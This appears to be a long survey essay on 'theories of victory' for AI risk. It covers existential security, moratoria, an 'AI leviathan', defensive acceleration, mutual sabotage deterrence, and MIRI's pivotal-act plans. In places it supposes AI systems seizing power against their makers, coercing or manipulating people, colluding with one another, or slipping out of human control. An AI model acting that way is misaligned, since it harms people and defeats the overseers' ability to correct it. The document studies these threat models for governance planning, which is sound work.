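Dividing the slope at p by its value at p = 0.5, which is 0.25, gives 4p(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.36 at p = 0.1 and about 0.08 at p = 0.02. An equivalent assumption is that each unit of work adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Work that adds 0.1 to this logarithm raises a 50% chance to about 52.5%, a 10% chance to 10.9% and a 2% chance to 2.2%. Other things being equal, a world at 2% would have to be nearly 13 times as likely as a world at 50% to deserve the same attention.

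Karnofsky was referring to the same curve when writing that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". At a 10% chance of success, effort still achieves a little over a third of what it could at even odds. The curve is also flat at the top, and some researchers now think the world is there because something like the first success story seems to them to be coming true. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If victory means only avoiding extinction, the formula's value falls from nearly 1 to between 0.19 and 0.29. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative work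 on alignment.

That is a reasonable decision if the estimate is right, but Transformer disputes the estimate. So does *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, although the researcher considers most current language models fairly well aligned. The formula cannot settle the disagreement because p is one of its inputs. Stein-Perlman admitted being confused about what p is in various worlds.

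Stein-Perlman also acknowledged limits in the formula. It works only for "nice" worlds, to which a single logistic curve applies. Suppose a planner lumps together two equally likely worlds, one with a 1% chance of doom and the other with a 99% chance. The average chance of victory is 50%, so the formula gives the mixture a tractability of 1. But each world scores only about 0.04 on its own, so work on the pair should score the same, and the planner has overrated it by a factor of 25. The calculation also assigns each piece of work to one world alone, even though preparing for AGI in 2030 is nearly as useful if it arrives in 2031.

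Stein-Perlman weakly suspected that the true curve has heavier tails than the logistic, so it flattens out more gradually. This would make nearly hopeless worlds even less promising for the same p, because the curve would stay shallow for longer as p rises from near zero. With a Cauchy curve, a standard heavy-tailed choice, the figure at 2% falls from about 0.08 to about 0.004. Such a change alters the exact weights but not the ranking of worlds.

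The division into victory and doom is a simplification too, though Stein-Perlman thought that similar conclusions would hold without it. A planner's definition of victory can still change the priorities. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving in some world but only a 50% chance of a future worth having, work on that world scores 0.36 when victory means survival. When victory means a good future, it scores 1 and ranks first. People who count only survival will therefore tend to neglect worlds where survival is likely but a good future is in doubt.

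### Outcomes that test the definition

This definition counts survival by luck as a full victory, which is reasonable as a judgement of the outcome. It becomes a problem if the survivors take their survival as proof that their methods work. *Playing in the dark*, a forum essay, compares AI safety with the Vietnam War, in which American analysts followed casualty figures and kill ratios that kept improving while the United States was losing the war. It concludes that "apparent success is weak evidence of skill". A government that had been lucky with one generation of AI might repeat the gamble with the next, and even small yearly risks accumulate over time.

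In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines "victory" as achieving two goals, "Safety" and "Benefits". Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some people have access to the main good things that superintelligent AI, far better than any expert at almost every mental task, could do for them. Carlsmith calls achieving Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure". He aims for victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary, and leaves open how much risk the benefits justify.

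How much people lose by avoiding the danger depends on how they avoid it. They might get most of the benefits of superintelligent agents from narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds instead. If they can't, they lose new medicines and also help with making the next AI systems safe and governing them, which is among the benefits Carlsmith cares about most. Losing that help might make a later catastrophe harder to prevent.

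Carlsmith also points out that humanity already has Safety without Benefits, while the threat remains. Under the least demanding definition, humanity would therefore be winning now, before it has dealt with the problem. That definition needs a date or an event after which the absence of catastrophe counts as victory. Carlsmith's stricter usage doesn't include one. A developer could achieve victory in this stricter sense by gaining safe access to superintelligence, even if a rogue system built by someone else was about to take over.

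Carlsmith's usage also allows for a lasting dictatorship that prevents an AI disaster. The Benefits condition requires only that somebody could use superintelligent AI well, so a totalitarian regime that uses it mainly for bad ends still meets the condition. In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that victories of this kind can be bad overall. In the Apollo project story, one state becomes strong enough to make others give up their AI programmes, and the story likewise places no limit on what that state does afterwards.

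Whether such a dictatorship counts as victory depends on which catastrophe people have in mind. The dictator has prevented extinction and AI takeover, but a regime that could never be removed might itself be an existential catastrophe. Permanently giving up AI's benefits would likewise be a victory unless most of humanity's potential depended on them, and people who agree on all the facts about AI could still disagree about whether it does.

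### Why some people keep the bar low

Defining victory as avoiding catastrophe lets people with different ideals work together. Carlsmith describes a typical loss of control as one in which AI systems coerce, manipulate or kill people so openly that almost everyone involved could see that something had gone horribly wrong. A socialist and a libertarian can both try to prevent this without first agreeing on who should own the AI or what to do with it. The US and Chinese governments in the fifth success story can do the same, which matters because neither is likely to accept the other's idea of a good future.

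Modest aims can also get results sooner. Karnofsky told Wiblin how animal advocates with Open Philanthropy funding had persuaded companies to promise cage-free eggs, when a legal ban on factory farming was nowhere near achievable. The advocates aimed to make the situation better, without claiming to make it good, and they succeeded because the companies could meet the demand cheaply. Karnofsky suggested a similar but not identical approach to AI companies. Carlsmith adds a moral reason for restraint, arguing that it is not for people now to "solve the whole future", and that they should put later people in a position to do their own part well.

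Allies who all fear a takeover may still disagree about how many years of medical progress to give up to prevent one, or about who should have the power to stop other countries' AI projects. They can guard against a dictator by adding permanent tyranny to the list of catastrophes, but then they have to agree on what makes a regime intolerable, and some possible allies will leave. The narrowest definition of catastrophe keeps the most allies, but some of them may count as a win an outcome that another ally dreads.

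## Victory as existential security

In June 2024, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock proposed a stricter meaning of victory in *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, a post for the think tank Convergence Analysis. They wanted AI governance to aim for existential security, a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible and stays that way. The risk has to stay negligible because a world that avoids catastrophe one year may face the same danger the next. The term came from earlier writing about existential risks of every kind, where it had a slightly different meaning.

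### A place where risk stays low

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its first thorough treatment in *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls existential security "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, quotes the main passages and looks into the term's origin. Searching the web in February 2020, a month before Ord's book appeared, Aird found only one relevant use, by the philosopher Will MacAskill in a 2018 podcast interview. Most of the other results called climate change an "existential security risk". Shortly after the book came out, Nathan Alexander Sears used the term differently, to mean an approach to security policy centred on human survival.

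Ord describes existential security as the first of three phases in a strategy for humanity. In the second, the "long reflection", people work out what future they want, and in the third they achieve it. The first phase requires people to get out of immediate danger and to build lasting safeguards. Ord compares these tasks to fighting the latest fire and making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat.

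Ord considers zero risk an impossible target, so he asks for a very low risk this century and a lower one in each century after that. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9%, then to 0.81%, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks a constant effort might be enough to keep the risk falling, because good institutions for managing risk would also protect later centuries and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

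The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential security* shortens this to "a stable state of negligible existential risk". This version omits the requirement that risk keep falling, so its meaning depends heavily on how low "negligible" is.

Convergence Analysis knew of Ord's idea well before 2024. Aird's summary was related to work with the organisation. It thanks David Kristoffersson, as do both of Convergence's 2024 posts on theories of victory.

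### From scenario planning to criteria

In the first of those posts, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, written for Convergence Analysis in February, Katzke (2024) argued that neither AI experts nor experienced forecasters could reliably predict how AI would develop. Experts disagreed widely in surveys, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. In a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress, the combined predictions only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, debated for months, but the two groups' estimates of AI risk did not converge.

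A planner who doesn't know which future is coming can still test a strategy against several scenarios. Katzke built scenarios from "strategic parameters", a term from *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* for features of the world that determine which interventions would work. For example, three possibilities for timing (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about five) and three for the difficulty of technical safety give nine scenarios. The planner has to consider the parameters together, because early AGI might be welcome if alignment is easy and disastrous if it is hard. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. One group whose work Katzke reviewed used 14 parameters, which gave more than 15 million scenarios.

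Testing a strategy also requires some measure of success. Katzke considered both threat models and theories of victory. Theories of victory might be more useful, because it is simpler to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid several. But Katzke found much less published work on them than on threat models, and considered some of it weak. In one story from *What success looks like*, alignment turns out to be easy. Katzke called this story "more of a hope than a plan of action".

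Katzke suggested that a theory of victory should be plausible, action-guiding and sustainable. A sustainable theory would keep reducing the yearly risk instead of holding it at a constant low level. According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the scenario research "directly formed the basis" for the June post. That post kept plausibility as a criterion, changed "action-guiding" to "prescriptive", and turned sustainability into a requirement that risk be negligible for a very long time. It also required a theory to work across many scenarios, which made the February post's method into a criterion.

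### The definition and its criteria

Katzke and Bullock define a theory of victory as an end state, which they call an "endgame", together with a strategy for reaching it. They expected the concept to bring strategic clarity and coherence. They set five criteria:

1. **Negligible risk.** The end state must reduce existential risk to a negligible level and hold it there, or reduce it further, for a very long time. They give an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years" as an example of what they require.
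2. **Open options.** The end state must not lock in a dystopia or even a mediocre future, and should leave time for something like Ord's long reflection.
3. **Plausibility.** A plan to persuade every AI company to stop at once, voluntarily, would fail.
4. **Guidance for action.** An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI for ever, but hoping for one gives nobody anything to do.
5. **Robustness.** The theory should meet the other criteria in all plausible scenarios.

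The second criterion excludes the permanent dictatorship that Carlsmith's definition of victory allows. The fourth excludes the scenarios in *Success without dignity* where humanity survives by luck. Even so, the end state only keeps a good future possible.

One commenter offered human extinction as a "novel theory of victory", a view the commenter did not share but attributed to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Richard Sutton. In the commenter's account, both see AI as humanity's "mind children" and think people should eventually bow out. Someone replied that extinction no more counts as a theory of victory than worldwide totalitarianism does. The reply is right under the post's definition, because humanity cannot keep its options open if it is extinct. But Schelling used winning to mean gaining according to one's own values, and in that sense someone who wanted humanity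 replaced could have a coherent theory of victory. Katzke and Bullock exclude this case by including a value judgement in the end state, which makes their definition narrower than the military one.

Robustness is less demanding than it first appears, because a theory can cover every scenario by having a plan for each. Katzke and Bullock expect a robust theory to be a set of conditional plans, with the end state and the strategy for reaching it depending on the scenario. But somebody then has to recognise in time which scenario the world is in, which brings back part of the forecasting problem that scenario planning was supposed to ease.

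Ord's existential security covered every existential risk, while the June post is about AI alone. The post notes that the best strategy against AI risk may not be the best overall, because advanced AI could help with nuclear, biological and climate risks. If two theories did equally well on AI risk, the one that gave humanity the benefits of advanced AI sooner might be preferable. Other risks also limit what security from AI can achieve. If AI posed a yearly risk of one in 1,000 and all other sources combined posed the same, humanity could expect to last about 500 years, rather than the 1,000 it could expect if AI were the only risk.

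### How low is negligible?

Katzke and Bullock anticipate the objection that risk management is a continual process, in which risk never becomes negligible. They answer that this is not good enough for existential risk, because any risk that isn't negligible makes a catastrophe all but certain in the end. With a constant yearly risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* years is:

R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

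A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, the example Katzke gave in February. This argument works against a process that leaves the annual risk unchanged, but not against one that keeps lowering it, and Ord describes existential security as that kind of continuing effort. He wants humanity to set a strict "risk budget" for its entire future and use it up slowly.

The formula can also be used to test the post's threshold. If the yearly risk is constant, the expected time to failure is one divided by that risk, so an expected time of 300 years means a yearly risk of one in 300.

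| Yearly risk | Expected time to failure | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe within 1,000 years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 100 years | 63% | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| 1 in 300, constant | 300 years | 28% | 96% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000, constant | 1,000 years | 10% | 63% | 0 |
| 1 in 5,000, constant | 5,000 years | 2% | 18% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | No finite average | 25% | 25% | 75% |

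An expected time to catastrophe of 300 years fits "several hundreds", but it implies a 28% chance of catastrophe in a century, which few people would call negligible. Even 1,000 years leaves a 10% chance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call a 10% chance of extinction from AI unacceptable and propose halting much of the world's AI research to avoid it. Reducing the chance of catastrophe to 1% a century requires an expected time of about 10,000 years.

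The threshold makes more sense if humanity needs security only while it plans its future, which the definition also allows. If planning took 20 years, an expected time of 300 years would mean a risk of about 6%, and 1,000 years would mean 2%. But the post doesn't specify how long careful planning takes, and a "long reflection" sounds like more than 20 years.

The last row of the table shows a different problem with thresholds based on the average time to failure. When the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, the risks for all future years add up to about 0.29, so the chance of never failing is about e^(−0.29), or 75%. That makes the average time to failure infinite, so this path would pass any such threshold despite a one-in-four chance of catastrophe within 100 years. A limit on the total risk over a stated period would be a better test.

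Existential security is also possible with a constant risk, if that risk is low enough. Aird notes that if the universe stays habitable for a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1%. A commenter on the February post similarly argued that if the expected time to failure were many millions of years, further reductions would matter less than other projects, and that the real challenge was reaching such a low rate. Katzke accepted that a constant risk this low would be sustainable, but was less sure that reaching it was the whole challenge. Katzke's example was nuclear risk, which might have been acceptably low after the Soviet Union collapsed if it had kept falling, but it didn't. Four months later, the criterion allowed risk to be "maintained (or further reduced)", which may reflect this exchange, though its example was hundreds or thousands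 of years rather than the commenter's millions.

Keeping any rate low for so long would depend on people not yet born. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) treats this as a coordination problem between generations. If the aim is a risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, at least 100,000 later generations would have to take no risk at all to make up for it. Each generation would make sacrifices for safety mainly for the benefit of others, and could do little to punish later ones for being reckless. Thorstad also doubts the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Anyone who believes humanity can reach existential security in Ord's sense has to accept that this hypothesis is at least possible.

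These calculations have to include the risk of slow routes to disaster as well as sudden ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the total risk into existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human control over events. If each accounts for half of a 1% yearly risk, a strategy that prevents every sudden catastrophe still leaves a yearly risk of 0.5%, which means about a 39% chance of failure over a century.

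### What people proposed for nuclear weapons

Katzke and Bullock tested the idea on nuclear weapons, which they consider the richest precedent. They judge that the world has never reached existential security from nuclear war. The world relies on mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from attacking because it would be destroyed in return. This works only to the extent that the nuclear powers act rationally. The post acknowledges that decades have passed without a nuclear attack, but that doesn't show the arrangement would last for centuries.

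Some scientists hoped for an international agreement. It had little chance during the Second World War, when, as the physicist Otto Frisch recalled, people on the Allied side assumed that German scientists were probably working on the same idea. Only the United States could make the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and the danger became existential only later, with hydrogen bombs and much larger arsenals. Katzke and Bullock therefore think an agreement might still have prevented the existential risk after the first bombs were built. The physicist Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in working with the Soviet Union to avoid an arms race, but the effort failed after Bohr met Winston Churchill, to whom Roosevelt deferred. Albert Einstein argued for a world government, and for a time Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, did too.

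The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted much the same end state, an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and control over all uranium. But in an essay written shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he proposed a very different strategy, in which the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist that nearly everyone else disarm. If this took "one or two wars", he argued, they would be short. Einstein responded to the idea of preventive war by arguing that even the easiest victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and require generations of policing the Soviet Union. Their disagreement, despite a shared desire for central control of the bomb, shows why Katzke and Bullock judge the strategy separately from the end state.

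AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect both strategies. Two differences make an agreement harder. Many scientists would have been reluctant to work on a bomb in peacetime because it has only one use, while AI promises better medicine and economic growth. Bomb programmes also need a state's resources, and satellites and inspectors can often detect them, whereas a thief can copy a trained AI model. But a country building a bomb doesn't have to worry that the bomb will escape its control. If losing control of advanced AI is likely enough, a country may be better off not building it even if it could win the race.

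### A moratorium on advanced AI

The first candidate for AI, a moratorium, resembles the agreement Bohr wanted. Countries would indefinitely stop AI development beyond some threshold. Katzke and Bullock cite Anthony Aguirre, who argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from less powerful systems, and can build superhuman ones later if it learns to make them safe. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who says enforcement would require governments to track all the graphics chips sold, lower the limit on training as algorithms improved, make no exceptions for their own militaries, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

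A successful moratorium does well on the first two criteria, since nobody builds the dangerous systems and humanity can lift the ban later, but making it last is difficult. Suppose it has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, half the breakdowns lead to catastrophe, and people restore the ban after the others. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.5% and the expected time until one 200 years, which falls short even of the post's lenient threshold.

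Precedents give mixed evidence on whether countries could manage this. Nuclear non-proliferation has mostly held since the Cold War, except in North Korea, but disarmament has been less successful, and countries have struggled to restrict fossil fuels. Katzke and Bullock add that people who wanted limits on nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while climate change built up slowly enough for experts to agree and for renewable energy to develop. Supporters of an AI moratorium may have neither advantage. Katzke and Bullock still judge the strategy plausible and prescriptive.

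The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is prescriptive. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The coalition would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms could make AI more capable without larger training runs.

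The paper argues that the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it today, but concedes that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. It describes a halt that could last decades, which is far short of several centuries but might be long enough to solve alignment and plan what to do next.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so they set the limit low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also does not establish a universal level of capability at which useful assistance becomes an existential danger. Any fixed limit on computing power will protect less as algorithms improve. A commenter on the June post argued that a permanent moratorium would have to control home computers and smartphones too, because a personal computer might eventually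 run a powerful model. The commenter thought that controlling data centres alone might work for 10 or 20 years, and favoured a temporary pause with heavy spending on alignment research. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a December 2024 follow-up that Convergence produced with Sammy Martin, warns that AI could advance very quickly after a pause if chips kept improving during it.

### An AI leviathan

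The second candidate, an "AI leviathan," would use AI itself to solve the problem of enforcement. It is a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could prevent anyone else from building transformative AI. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape lawless conflict by submitting to a sovereign. Several countries might create a leviathan together, or the first developer might impose it on the others. Imposing it would be close to Russell's plan for the American bomb and to what some writers call a pivotal act.

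Katzke and Bullock draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that an agency able to enforce treaties on the vital interests of rival states would in effect have to be a "global superintelligent Leviathan". Others had considered less extreme versions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes "existential safety systems", organisations of people, automated tools or both whose main purpose is to protect the world from existential risks, and warns that someone might misuse their power, accidentally or deliberately. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses "AI Leviathan" differently, for a group of AI systems that cooperate to restrain selfish ones. Such a group could also concentrate power, and its members might collude.

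A leviathan could plausibly keep risk low for a very long time if people remained in control of it. It does worst on keeping options open, since humanity might be unable to correct a mistake in its design. Samuel Hammond, who wrote a series of essays on the subject, argues for a "bounded leviathan" that people can still control. Katzke and Bullock reply that anyone who can control the leviathan can also misuse it, so a safeguard against lock-in gives malicious or unwise people a way to weaken the moratorium. They call the strategy plausible if somebody has solved the problem of technical control. They also call it prescriptive, but it offers less guidance than that label suggests because, as they concede, it leaves out who should build the system, when it should receive power and how it would represent everyone's interests.

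Katzke and Bullock also give a rule for choosing between the first two candidates. A leviathan isn't worth it, they write, if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. This compares one plan's chance of failure with the other's chance of success, and it can give the wrong answer. Let *a* be the chance that the AI has problematic goals and *m* the chance that a moratorium succeeds. With *a* at 30% and *m* at 20%, the rule rejects the leviathan, although it has up to a 70% chance of working and the moratorium has 20%. If a failed moratorium always led to catastrophe, the leviathan would be the riskier choice only when:

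a > 1 − m

A failed moratorium might not lead to catastrophe. If it did so with probability *c*, the condition would become a > (1 − m)c. When *c* is 30%, the right-hand side is 24%, and the leviathan is again the riskier choice. The comparison therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is after a moratorium fails, which the post's rule leaves out.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) soon made a stronger case against trying to be first. It examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because whoever has it first would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Such an advantage would also require AI capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when a developer is most likely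 to lose control. Even a controlled system would give the people in charge of it enough power to undermine democracy at home.

These arguments don't rule out the cooperative route to a leviathan, but they make the first-mover route look much worse than it did in June. Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint to racing if each could verify what the others were doing. A state would then race only if it believed others would. They prefer a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, which is closer to the moratorium.

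### Defensive acceleration

The third candidate has no close nuclear counterpart. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack but can't stop one already under way, while AI might strengthen defence as well as attack. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term "defensive acceleration" for promoting technologies that favour defence. The idea developed from Bostrom's 2002 proposal that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For AI, defensive acceleration would mean using advanced systems to improve cybersecurity, protection against disease and technical safety research until defensive uses permanently outpace offensive ones.

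If that happened, Katzke and Bullock think, the risk might become negligible, and options would stay open because no technology would be off limits for ever. But much of the argument depends on that condition. Better defence against attacks would also do little to prevent a gradual loss of human control, which needs no attacker. To carry out the strategy, Katzke and Bullock recommend public research funding, financial incentives and bans on offensive technologies. They doubt that private companies, which do most to advance AI, would prioritise defence without such measures. It may also be unclear beforehand which technologies are defensive. They conclude that the approach is plausible but challenging, and that it might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

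Whether defensive acceleration works may depend on timing. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* points out that a whole society usually has to adopt a defensive technology, through legal and voluntary means, while a single attacker needs only one working weapon. Defence therefore does better if AI arrives slowly. The commenter who worried about home computers thought that attack had the advantage for now and that an AI leviathan was the only workable plan in the long run. The commenter also thought many steps toward defensive acceleration would obstruct a leviathan, and so wanted people to abandon the strategy until the technology changed.

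Katzke and Bullock did not choose among their three candidates or test them against the scenarios that robustness calls for. The December follow-up, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, came close to such a test by comparing three related strategies across different timelines and degrees of alignment difficulty. No strategy was best in every case, and the paper cautions that even a successful one might not guarantee complete existential security.

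### A balance among several powers

One reader of the June post suggested a fourth possibility, in which a few powers all have advanced AI but avoid conflict, either because they get along or because each could destroy the others. The reader suspected that this was not robust enough to include. Another commenter agreed, saying it would encourage a race for greater intelligence and power and would probably turn into something else within a few years.

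*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) later described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a balance meant to prevent that race. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps first by cyberattack and, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position, and suggest ways to make it more stable, such as agreeing in advance how a dispute would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

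MAIM partly answers the commenter's objection, because it would stop states from racing to greater power instead of trusting them to remain equal. But Katzke and Bullock rejected MAD as existential security because it depends on leaders reading threats correctly and responding rationally, and MAIM depends on this too. MAIM may also become less stable as technology improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic attack. A balance like this might last long enough for states to negotiate something better, but to serve as a permanent end state, its yearly chance of breakdown would have to be far lower than anyone has shown to be achievable.

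## Victory as the end of the acute risk period

Some writers place victory at the end of the acute risk period, the span of time in which the development of powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, because humanity might reach that point long before anyone could promise centuries of safety. Unlike existential security, which requires the risk to stay low, the end of this period is a turning point, after which people can debate the future without a deadline.

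The phrase "acute risk period" goes back at least to 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with technical research on making AI safe, published two posts on its strategy. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2017), published in the spring, said that MIRI's researchers now thought AGI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035, and promised a fuller account of the strategic situation. *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2017), published in December, outlined that account and used the phrase, which the spring post had not. The copy on the EA Forum is titled *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). The idea of ending the danger altogether is older than the phrase, since the spring post had already referred readers to Daniel Dewey's "Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff".

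### MIRI's chain of reasoning

MIRI reached its plan by backchaining, the method a forum writer would recommend in 2022 for finding a theory of victory. From the outcome it wanted back to something people could do in 2017, the chain runs as follows:

1. People eventually work out what the best long-run future would be, and bring it about.
2. Before that they need a stable period in which to improve their knowledge and judgement, because anyone who rushes to lock in one idea of the best future will probably get it wrong.
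3. The stable period can begin only when the acute risk period has ended.
4. To end it, somebody has to use a technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of specific scientific and engineering tasks.
6. Somebody must therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities those tasks require.
7. The builders need a large enough lead to spend time on safety, along with tight security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of how their system works.
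8. Leading researchers must therefore steer the field early toward designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI aimed its own research at the last step. It believed that no existing project met all the conditions in the seventh.

The third step explains why ending the acute risk period takes priority over everything else. If AGI might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that pressure to turn out catastrophically badly. The stable period that follows resembles Ord's long reflection. People could also use it to solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI, so in 2017 MIRI thought humanity could end the acute risk period before fully solving alignment.

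More than four years before Clarke's overview, this plan had an end state, a causal path and actions for the present. MIRI offered it as the most plausible explanation of a good outcome, if one occurs, and not as a forecast of success. It thought other paths deserved some resources too. In that month's newsletter, MIRI called the plan "the likeliest sequence of events that could lead to good global outcomes", which does not imply that the sequence was probable. MIRI also promised to explain its view in more detail in the near future, but a reader who had found nothing further later asked on the forum when this would happen.

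### Why one careful developer is not enough

A developer who builds a safe AGI removes the danger from that one system. Other developers keep working, the knowledge spreads, and more of them become able to build something dangerous. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, that chance rises only to 0.9^9, or about 39%. If ten more developers then enter the field, each with the same 10% risk, it falls to about 14%.

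MIRI compared the acute risk period to dealing from a deck of cards in which a few aces represent superintelligences. People keep dealing until an ace turns up. Harmless cards don't change the rest of the deck, so safety requires a card that stops the dealing or changes which aces are left.

The argument is weaker if safe systems come to outnumber unsafe ones and hold them in check, as Karnofsky hoped, because then nobody would have to stop every careless developer. That would depend on defence keeping up with attack, which MIRI's researchers doubt, mainly because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

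MIRI's writers used "pivotal act" for an action that secures a good outcome or makes one much more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post defending the strict definition, quotes it as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered events that destroy the world. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI system scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. This would not save the world by itself, but the researchers could do a century of unhurried safety work in under four days.

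The definition was strict so that nobody could stretch it to fit a favourite project. A grant applicant might argue that AI will put lorry drivers out of work, that unemployment will slow economic growth, that slower growth will make countries more hostile, and that hostility will make an arms race harder to avoid. Even if every link is true, research on lorry drivers would be one small influence among many, and the danger would remain afterwards. Strategists later wanted theories of victory to be just as strict.

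### Critch's objection

Many people had a more forceful example in mind, in which one team with a safe AGI would shut down all the other AGI projects, by force if not by violence. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch described acquaintances in and around effective altruism who thought this was the best or only way to reduce existential risk. Critch considered their arguments flawed and thought the conclusion harmed any institution that adopted it. He thought it fortunate that successful AI laboratories did not seem to have done so.

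A company's plan to shut down its competitors could do harm by giving them a reason to hurry and governments a reason to seize or sabotage the company. The company would also have to recruit people willing to override every government on earth, and then trust them with the means to do so.

Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), kept the idea that humanity might need to change course but proposed dividing the work among many people and institutions. Critch accepted that this would require more coordination, but it might be more practicable, and nobody would have to take such extreme risks.

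One critic welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and objected only to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* defends the strict definition and says that most people picked up the term from context, especially after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and never read the article that defines it. This matters for Critch's case because the definition doesn't require the act to be secret, unilateral or forcible. MIRI's 2017 plan had allowed for AGI to be developed by anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration. A commenter on the post still wanted to drop the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line between pivotal actions and all others and nudges people toward heroic plans, which are rarely how anyone makes a complex system safer.

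Critch's objection is strong against a company that plans to act alone, but it doesn't change the end condition. A process with a hundred participants must still reach a point where careless developers can no longer cause a catastrophe. Without a test for whether it has reached that point, the term "pivotal process" could become broad enough to include people with only an incidental role, such as lorry drivers.

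### From a leading project to an international halt

MIRI itself moved away from the 2017 plan. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) told supporters that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and that it had turned toward policy and public communication from mid-2023. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) was not convinced that promoting cooperation to buy time was a better use of extra effort than working on mind uploading.

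*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI's technical governance team, sets out the new strategy and about 400 research questions. It compares four scenarios by how much of each major risk remains.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
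| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

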